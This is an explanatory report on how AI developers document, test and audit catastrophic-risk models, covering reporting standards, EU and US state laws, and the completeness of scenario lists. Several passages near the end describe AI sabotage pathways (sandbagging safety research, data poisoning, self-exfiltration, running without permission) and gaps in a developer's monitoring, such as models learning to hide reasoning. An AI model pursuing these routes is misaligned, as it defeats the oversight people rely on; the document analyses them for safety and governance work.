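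Experts also differ over what counts as testing a risk model. Nobody can compare a forecast with a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. SUBSAFE's engineers refuse to certify a submarine based on forecasts that can't be checked this way. Some of the workshop's specialists would accept checking parts of a risk model and testing whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change.

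Touzet and colleagues want independent audits and a regulator to make the decision. Karnofsky supports outside review but calls it experimental, and he worries that a company would have little recourse against a reviewer who judged it unfairly.

The last dispute is about pace. The NRC's methods took decades to develop and suit plants that rarely change. Karnofsky wants risk management to move as fast as the AI companies do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* instead describes a halt under which the companies would have to wait for safety science to catch up.

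## What must be written down, and what the law requires

Outsiders can check a company's risk model only if it is written down clearly, however often the company revises it. WASH-1400 was very long, and its reviewers still struggled to follow its reasoning. AI developers also publish long reports, but a report's length is a poor guide to whether readers can test its conclusion.

### What an outsider needs to do

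Developers should write for someone who knows the field but took no part in the work, such as a cybersecurity specialist at another organisation. From the documents alone, this person should be able to retrace the reasoning, see which evidence the conclusion depends on, and find out what would change it.

In the worked example of criminals who break into company networks, AI raises the expected damage from $100 million to $400 million a year. If the developer gives all four factors, the specialist can reproduce that result in a minute by multiplying them.

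The specialist can see which evidence matters most to the conclusion by returning one input at a time to its old value. The developer expects AI to double both the number of attempts and the success rate. If only one of them doubles, the total is $200 million, and the increase is $100 million instead of $300 million. Suppose the figure for attempts comes from police records, and the figure for success comes from an afternoon's discussion among experts. If the experts are wrong and the success rate stays the same, two-thirds of the increase disappears, so the specialist knows to question the success figure.

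The developer should also say in advance what count would prove its estimate wrong, because otherwise it can find an excuse for almost any count. It predicts eight successful attacks a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three or fewer successes in a year is about 4% if the prediction is right, and about 86% if the true average is still two. The developer could therefore write that it will withdraw the estimate if investigators count three or fewer in a year.

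### A minimum list

Nine items would give the specialist enough to work with. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Item | Reason to include it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | Readers need to know which system and which harms the conclusion covers | The exact version of the AI model; one year of break-ins by criminal groups |
| Scenarios kept and rejected | A missing scenario counts as zero risk | Criminal groups kept; employees, hostile states and AI acting alone rejected, with a reason for each |
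| Data | Readers can check its source and age | Where the figure of 100 groups came from, and for which years |
| Assumptions | A different choice could change the result | The number of groups stays at 100; attempts succeed or fail independently |
| Experts | Readers can judge their knowledge and their interests | Who raised the success rate to 2%, their experience, and who pays them |
| Uncertainty | A single figure looks more certain than it is | A success rate of 1% to 4% with AI gives $200 million to $800 million |
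| Dissent | An average or a consensus can bury a good objection | Any expert's estimate far from 2%, with the reasoning |
| Safeguards relied on | The conclusion may fail if they do | Whether the 2% assumes that the filters against hacking requests work |
| Change history | Readers can tell new evidence from a change of method | The date and reason for every revised figure |

Each rejected scenario needs only a line or two giving the reason for leaving it out, so that readers can challenge that reason. For example, if the developer writes that it left out attacks by employees because they can already get into the network, a reader can reply that AI might help them do far more damage once inside.

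A dissenting view can matter more than the number of experts who hold it suggests. Suppose four of five experts put the success rate with AI at 2% and the fifth puts it at 10%. The median of 2% gives the published figure of $400 million, while the fifth expert's estimate gives $2 billion. That expert may be mistaken, or may be the only one who has investigated this type of attack, and readers can't tell which without seeing the reasoning.

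Names are harder to publish than numbers because some experts, such as specialists in biological weapons, may have good reasons to stay anonymous. In that case, the public version can describe the person's experience and financial ties, and the company can give the name to reviewers.

In comments on a draft of the European Union's rules, industry representatives complained that routine six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. This is a fair objection to repeating unchanged material, but a weaker one to having analysts record each assumption once, when they make it.

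### Reporting standards for capability tests

The most detailed published standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only one input to a risk model, the results of capability tests. It applies to benchmarks that measure whether an AI model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before proposing it.

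STREAM is a list of 28 criteria in six groups. Some are basic, such as stating how many questions the test had. Others cover the exact version of the AI model, the safeguards active during the test, the testers' efforts to bring out the model's full ability, and the scores of human experts. The last group covers how the company interpreted the results. The company should state what would falsify its conclusion, describe notable disagreements, and say how long staff had to study the results before release.

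McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM to CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials. They stress that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could score well by clearly describing a bad test. But a clear description gives outsiders a chance to notice that the test is bad.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts separately graded most of the tests and settled their differences in meetings, then sent the results to the companies for comment.

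Many of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, which left 23 to compare. At least one report met 16 of these in full or in part for at least one test. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the AI model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would falsify the conclusion. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, at least in part, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The analysts picked these companies because they were among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

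Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but did not explain that it might hide an improvement.

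Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because one of the human scores came from a harder version of its test. Still, a reader who learns that the model performs about as well as experts, or better, would view the risk very differently from one who learns only that it beat earlier models.

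A separate standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work, including conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' biological abilities, used the standard when reporting on GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days for the evaluation, although AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. A reader who knows this will give a reassuring result less weight.

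These standards cover only the test. Neither requires a developer to explain why it assumed 100 criminal groups or why it ignored hostile states. A full standard for risk models would also have to cover the steps from the test score to the harm.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to asking for those steps. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), may show that they comply by other means. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement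 from 2 August 2026, when the Commission could start to demand information or order a recall.

A company that signs the Code must examine four risks for each such AI model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it must write scenarios, use them to build a risk model with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate", so the Code does not settle the dispute over whether to use numbers.

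The company then explains itself in a Model Report, which must contain:

- a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model;
- the results of the risk modelling, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the AI model's abilities fully drawn out;
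- the test results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations.

The conditions for failure and the random samples would fill two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in every report. The Code also requires a version number and a log of changes when a company updates its report. It doesn't require companies to report dissent, and its only requirement related to rejected scenarios is a description of how the company identified its risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for companies, draws mainly on the Code and partly on California's law. It includes a promise to publish the risks a company considered and its reasons for including or excluding each.

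The EU's AI Office, which oversees these companies, receives the Model Report by the time the AI model goes on sale, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Companies must keep further technical records for at least ten years and provide them on request. The Office can therefore examine the content of a risk model as well as confirm that it exists, though how thoroughly it does so depends on its staff.

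Companies that have signed the Code must let qualified independent evaluators test the AI model, although NPR reports that the EU only recommends outside evaluators. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that hasn't signed can argue that it meets the AI Act in some other way.

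### The American state laws

The binding American duties come from three states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

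The three laws are similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three require a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose AI models people in those states can use, wherever the developer has its offices.

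The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but puts most of its duties on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Only a handful of AI models have passed the computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

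A large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and its own use of its models. With each new release, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. The law doesn't require scenarios, assumptions or a probability, so a developer could comply and still leave most of the nine items blank.

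It also defines catastrophe narrowly. The AI model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The worked example falls outside this definition because each break-in costs $50 million and even the whole year's damage is only $400 million. A cyberattack counts only if the AI model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so attacks in which criminals direct the AI model would seem to fall outside the law, regardless of the damage. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a company to consider whether its AI model makes large-scale attacks easier for human criminals.

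### What an Illinois audit checks

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also list the people involved, explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest, and sign the report.

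The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. Such an audit could catch serious failures. For example, an auditor who compared Anthropic's written safeguards with its systems might have noticed that its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors.

But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with a framework that the developer wrote. The developer can still pass if the framework has no scenario for sabotage by an AI model, or gives far too low a probability that an attack would succeed. A strict, detailed framework also gives the auditor more to find fault with than a vague one, so companies may write fewer specific promises. A law that listed minimum contents would make this harder to do.

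The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that private citizens can't sue under any of the three laws.

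### Rules for auditors, and promises from companies

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, regulates organisations that audit AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for these "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess an AI system's risks and explain their methods and measurements. They must also report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

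A companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together the two laws may produce qualified auditors before anyone in California has to use them, and Illinois will need them in 2028.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar scheme.

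On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This wording allows either one. An auditor may only compare a company's conduct with its rules, while an evaluator may test the AI model itself. Neither necessarily examines the risk model that connects the company's rules to the AI model.

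The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they document | Who sees it | What others check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories with the most capable AI models | Scenarios, risk modelling, tests, reasons for release | AI Office in full; public summary where needed | AI Office can examine the content | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
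| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, transparency reports, incidents | Public and state | No compulsory audit | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, transparency reports, incidents | Public and state | No compulsory audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The same, plus an audit report | Auditor in full; public and state with redactions | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
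| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Methods, funding, governance | State | Auditors' competence and independence | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Entries in a state register | State | Independence, transparency and integrity | Signed September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Audits | Licensed auditors | Audits under federal oversight | Discussion draft only |
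| White House accord | Six companies | Work with an auditor or evaluator | Nobody by legal right | Safety practices | Signed September 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together set a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate everywhere. If so, that standard mostly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. No American law yet requires a developer to show an outsider how it concluded that a risk is "very low".

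### Disclosure and secrecy

Some of the information a reviewer needs would also help an attacker. A good risk model for biological weapons identifies the steps at which novices usually fail, how much an AI model helps with each, and which requests get past the filters. If published in full, it could serve as a guide for attackers. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but warn that companies have often hidden evidence for worse reasons. The drugmaker Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug.

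Publication can also expose commercial secrets, since a description of how a company trains or monitors its AI models can save a competitor years of work. A company that must publish everything may decide to write less down. If test questions are published, a later AI model may learn them in training and score well for that reason alone. Reed and colleagues think a single example question would give readers most of what they need while keeping the rest of the test private.

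The usual compromise is to give reviewers the full version and the public a redacted one. In McCaslin and colleagues' scheme, the company gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. Illinois lets developers cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed material for five years.

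Marking the cuts matters as much as limiting them. If a company removes a scenario that contributes $100 million to a total risk of $400 million without saying so, readers see a risk of $300 million and have no reason to doubt it. The company could instead note that it has withheld one scenario, that the scenario accounts for a quarter of the total, and that a named reviewer has read it.

Companies can often withhold dangerous details and still show their reasoning. In the worked example, the company could number the four steps of a break-in without saying what they are. Readers could still multiply the steps' success rates and ask why the company treats all four as equally hard. If the company also removed the rates, readers would have to trust the result without being able to check it.

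The compromise depends on somebody competent reading the full version. In the EU, the AI Office receives it and can act on it. In Illinois, the law entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor is the only outsider with a right to the unredacted documents, and must assess whether the developer complied but need not assess whether its risk estimate is right.

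## Whether the list of scenarios can be complete

Even an auditor who reads every unredacted page sees only the scenarios the developer thought of. The auditor can redo a calculation or ask where a number came from, but has nothing to check for a scenario the developer missed.

Nobody can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, because that would require comparing it with another list already known to be complete. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick suggested a partial solution, adding a final entry for all other scenarios. The list then covers everything by definition, but the analyst has to assign that entry a probability without knowing which scenarios it contains. Engineers have ways to shrink the final entry and a few ways to roughly estimate its probability.

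### Known gaps and unknown gaps

In a draft of its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC separated two kinds of omission. Analysts leave out some known factors because they have no agreed method for including them, and they leave out others because nobody has recognised them yet. The worked example of criminal groups has a known gap, since more groups may join in if break-ins start to pay better. It may also have unknown gaps, such as a type of attack that no criminal has tried.

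Analysts can often estimate the most that a known gap could add to the total risk. For other gaps, the NRC recommends monitoring what happens after a decision and using that feedback to correct problems. This suits a utility that has started testing a pump less often, because a pump can fail without hurting anyone. An AI developer can learn from small incidents in the same way, but it can't wait for an epidemic before correcting a gap in its risk model.

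Analysts also deliberately leave out scenarios that look too unlikely or too mild to matter, because they can't model everything in detail. Engineers call this screening. A later edition of the NRC's guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), counts screening as a form of completeness uncertainty too.

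Suppose the developer in the worked example, whose total is $400 million a year, drops every scenario that would add less than 1% of that, or $4 million. If it drops 50 scenarios that would each add $3 million, it leaves out $150 million. A screening rule therefore also needs a limit on what the dropped scenarios could add up to. It needs an expiry date too, because a dropped scenario can later exceed the cutoff. For example, if AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate in one of the $3 million scenarios, the damage from that scenario rises to $12 million.

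### Catalogues and allowances

Engineers who plan underground stores for nuclear waste have a harder version of this problem, because they must predict what will happen over thousands of years. They start from catalogues of "features, events and processes". A crack in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the slow corrosion of a waste container is a process. For each entry, the engineers either include it in their scenarios or record why they left it out, for example because it is too unlikely or would have too little effect. National programmes can compare their catalogues with an international one and may find entries that they missed but another country listed.

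AI developers could share a catalogue in the same way. Readers could then see if a company had left out a scenario, such as theft of the AI model by an employee, whereas today they have to think of that possibility themselves. But the catalogue would give less protection than it does underground, because an attacker, unlike rock, might seek out a failure that the engineers forgot.

Insurers set aside money for the last line of the table. Their computer models of hurricanes and earthquakes leave out some kinds of disaster and some knock-on losses. Insurers list the omissions they know about, estimate them roughly, and add an allowance to the model's figure. If a quarter of an insurer's past losses came from sources its model leaves out, and the model now predicts $400 million, that figure is probably three-quarters of the total, so the insurer should plan for about $533 million.

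Insurers can use past claims to set an allowance for scenarios missing from their lists. AI developers have no past catastrophes to use, but they do have smaller incidents. A company could count how many of last year's incidents fitted a scenario it had already written down. This is a weak guide to catastrophes, which may arise in different ways from small incidents, but if incidents repeatedly fit no listed scenario, the company has good reason to distrust its list.

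### Searching in several directions

A team can begin with a harm, such as a week-long power cut across a country, and ask what would have to happen first. This keeps attention on outcomes that matter, but the team finds only routes to harms it has already imagined. The team can also begin with what the AI model can do and ask where that might lead, as Wisakanto and colleagues propose with their "aspects". This can reveal unfamiliar harms, but it also produces many dull or far-fetched possibilities.

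Some researchers use a grid so that neither search is limited to the scenarios analysts usually think of. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, including intent, the entity responsible and how far the harm reaches, then traces each risk step by step from hazard to harm. If each dimension had only two values, there would be 128 combinations to consider for each risk. Most would be uninteresting, but an analyst who had considered only deliberate harm would have to look at the accidental cases. The six risks include cyberattacks and environmental damage, neither of which is among the three core threat models in Anthropic's August report.

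Nancy Leveson, who objected that safety arguments encourage people to look for agreement, developed a different kind of search, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, what instructions pass down and what information comes back. For every instruction or other control action, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for causes. These causes need not involve a failure, because parts that work as designed can still cause an accident together.

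Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI models illustrates how to apply the four questions. The details in the right-hand column come from Mowshowitz's review of the August report, and he identified them without using STPA.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example from Anthropic's monitoring |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The monitors skip steps in which the AI model uses no tools, even if it is planning or persuading someone |
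| It happens when it does harm | If the company used the monitors' findings in training, the AI model could learn to hide its reasoning |
| It comes too late | The main system reads records after the AI model has acted |
| It stops too soon | A second filter, which removes false alarms, also discards some real ones |

Someone thinking only about a scheming AI might find the first of these but miss the second, which begins with engineers trying to improve the model. STPA's weakness is that analysts can examine only the controls they have drawn. If they leave out a contractor who can switch off a filter, they won't ask any of the four questions about that contractor.

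Developers can also use open-ended red-teaming, in which skilled people try to cause trouble without being given a list of scenarios. A METR staff member did this to Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took that as good news, but he changed his mind after feedback from an AI model he was using to edit, because the result could also be read to mean that the known weaknesses were worse than the new ones. The exercise also showed that the company's own list had been incomplete, and a single tester is unlikely to have found everything missing from it.

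### Counting what two teams missed

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose Team A finds 20 scenarios, Team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's scenarios, so it has probably found about half of all there are, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25 different scenarios, which leaves about five that neither has found. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

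If the two lists had only five scenarios in common, the estimated total would be 60, and half of those would be missing from both lists. Adding more analysis to either list would not have revealed this.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Specialists read the same papers and worry about the same well-known dangers, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of missing scenarios comes out too low. Five is therefore closer to a minimum. The teams also have to agree on when two descriptions count as one scenario, and their choice can change the estimate a great deal.

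An outside reader can sometimes find a missing scenario without compiling a complete list of their own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February report, identified a scenario the company had left out, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it. A company that treats full automation as its warning sign could respond too late. The omission looks more serious because, according to The Next Web, Anthropic believed by August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and still didn't think AI could replace its researchers.

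### The chance that the argument is wrong

A missing scenario is one of several ways a careful risk estimate can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of the catastrophe assuming the report's argument is sound. Most of the risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong, as with the hypothetical company that was 99% sure of its safety argument.

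Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the developer's argument holds plus the risk if it fails, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a developer states a risk of one in a million, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. The first part is just under 1 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails.

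| Stated risk | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 101 in a million |

In the second row, the developer's stated risk is a thousand times smaller, but the total barely changes. The developer would do much better to have someone look for flaws in the argument.

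A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific papers contain serious errors. One study of a large medical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is presumably higher. These figures come mostly from medicine, and the rate in other fields may be higher or lower.

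They identify three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out or distort something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. A missing scenario is a failure of the model, like predicting an asteroid's path without including a planet whose gravity will bend it. If each of the three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the total in the first row rises to about 31 in a million.

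Calculation errors alone can use up that margin. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more accurate, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable chance of error in each simple calculation. A risk model with 100 such calculations would then have almost a 10% chance of containing at least one error. Most errors would change the result little, but nobody knows in advance which ones would matter.

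Experts' published estimates of very small risks can change by a factor of ten. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how physicists assessed whether a particle collider could crush the Earth into a small ball of "strange matter". Under one set of assumptions, they put the risk below 1 in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. In a revised paper, they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and no longer judged what level of risk was acceptable. Because the revised figure was lower, the change doesn't show that the first one understated the danger.

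Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, greater uncertainty could as easily mean a lower risk as a higher one. This doesn't hold for an estimate of one in a million, because the risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Another objection is that the method proves too much, since every argument might be wrong and the total can never reach zero. They reply that adding a second, independent argument lowers the total. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail once in a million times, and the total in the first row falls back to about 1 in a million. If the second argument instead fails in one of every ten cases where the first does, the total is about 2 in a million.

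The method's main weakness is the third column of the table, the risk of catastrophe if the argument fails. Nobody has good evidence for that number, and the total is almost proportional to whatever guess is used. Regulators therefore can't use the formula to determine the risk, but developers can use it to see that a stated risk of one in a million means little unless the argument behind it is much more reliable than most published science.

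### Nine pathways, then eight

Anthropic's claims about sabotage show how a developer argues that its list is long enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the nine pathways that the company examined:

1. doing poor work across much of the company's safety research;
2. sabotaging particular safety projects;
3. hiding weaknesses in code for later AI models to use;
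4. poisoning the data used to train later models;
5. leaking information to harm the developer;
6. copying itself to outside computers and operating there;
7. running inside the company without permission;
8. sabotaging research at other large AI developers;
9. sabotaging decisions in major governments.

Anthropic (2025) presented its nine pathways as the most salient and did not claim that they were the only ones. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the pilot report, the report's lead author called them representative. Anthropic still reasoned that if the risk from each of the nine was low, the overall risk of sabotage was low. METR agreed with that step and found no significant problem with it.

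In February 2026 the list had eight pathways, as METR (2026) recorded in its review of the sabotage assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. The pathway about leaks was no longer on it. Anthropic's February report also had a short section headed "Other pathways". Dropping a pathway may be sensible, but a reader who sees only the newer list can't tell that it was ever there. A change history should record such a removal and the reason for it.

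The August report kept the eight scenarios and used Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, to dismiss accidental misalignment outside them. The company's main argument for this claim is that it thought carefully about what could happen and listed what it found.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful but rejects the claim that success against the listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones. If a company thinks of eight dangers, builds defences against them and finds that the defences work, it has learned little about a ninth danger. He compares this to testing a student on questions the student has already practised. Results on the eight would be good evidence about other dangers only if the company had not prepared specifically for those eight.

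To test his objection, outsiders could write new pathways after the company has finalized its safeguards, and the company could then work out whether the safeguards would stop them. A perfect score would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the safeguards stopped all ten pathways in a fair sample, the company could be 95% confident only that no more than about a quarter of such pathways would get through.

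Some of Anthropic's general claims are a better reply than its claim about careful thought, because they count against sabotage by any pathway. For example, the pilot report claims that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. A model without dangerous goals would not look for a pathway beyond the eight listed. If the general claims are right, they cover many unlisted scenarios.

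Anthropic's list of eight pathways mostly describes an AI model that means to undermine someone. It doesn't cover harm that a model causes while pursuing something else. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to the attack on Hugging Face was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. A long list can still miss a whole class of events if every item on it starts from the same assumption.

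### Risks that nobody owns

Companies can also leave out a scenario because they decide it belongs in a different document. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard uses "orphan" for a risk that matters but falls under no framework.

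Maynard's main example is persuasion. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked the danger that AI models would change people's beliefs, using a graded scale like those for cyberattacks and weapons. The company removed this category in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It still addressed persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse, but these had no published thresholds. In May 2026 a similar risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but regulators had begun to influence the list.

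He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would hurt the company's competitiveness. The first three serve a legitimate purpose. A catastrophic-risk framework that covered every harm would lose focus, and a minimum severity is a normal screening rule. The fourth is a business reason that a safety engineer would not accept. Even the first is dangerous when left unstated, because the risks that are hardest to measure are often the least understood.

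A developer can also change the threshold within a category. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mowshowitz thinks substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will consider only that route. He also finds it odd that the report's core threat models omit cyberattacks, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

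### What a developer could claim

A developer can't honestly claim that its list is complete, and "sufficient" is hard to test unless the developer explains what would make it insufficient. It can describe the search, the omissions and the allowance for everything else. For the worked example, with invented figures, such a claim might read:

> This assessment covers break-ins for money by criminal groups over one year. The security team is responsible for attacks by hostile states and assesses them separately. Two teams working independently listed 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 in common, which suggests that at least five more exist. The developer modelled 12 of the 25 listed scenarios, which add up to $400 million a year, and dropped the other 13, which together could add at most $30 million. Last year, 3 of 12 incidents fitted no scenario on the list, so the developer adds a further $130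 million as a rough allowance. The developer will reopen the assessment after any incident that fits no listed scenario.

Every sentence in it makes a claim that a critic could challenge, for example by showing that the teams had talked to each other, that one of the dropped scenarios is worth $50 million by itself, or that a fourth incident didn't fit.

Anthropic rates risks in words, so it couldn't add a dollar allowance for unlisted pathways. It could still say which of those pathways its general claims would cover and which they wouldn't, starting with incidental harm. It could also publish why it removed leaks from the list.

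## Whether the estimates can be tested

A developer that has listed its scenarios and added an allowance for unlisted ones still has to show that its numbers are right. If the event has never happened, the developer can't compare the estimate with an outcome, but it can test the estimate's components.

In the worked example, the inputs are the four factors, and the structure is the formula that multiplies them. The formula produces intermediate predictions, such as 400 attempted break-ins a year, and a final figure of $400 million a year with AI.

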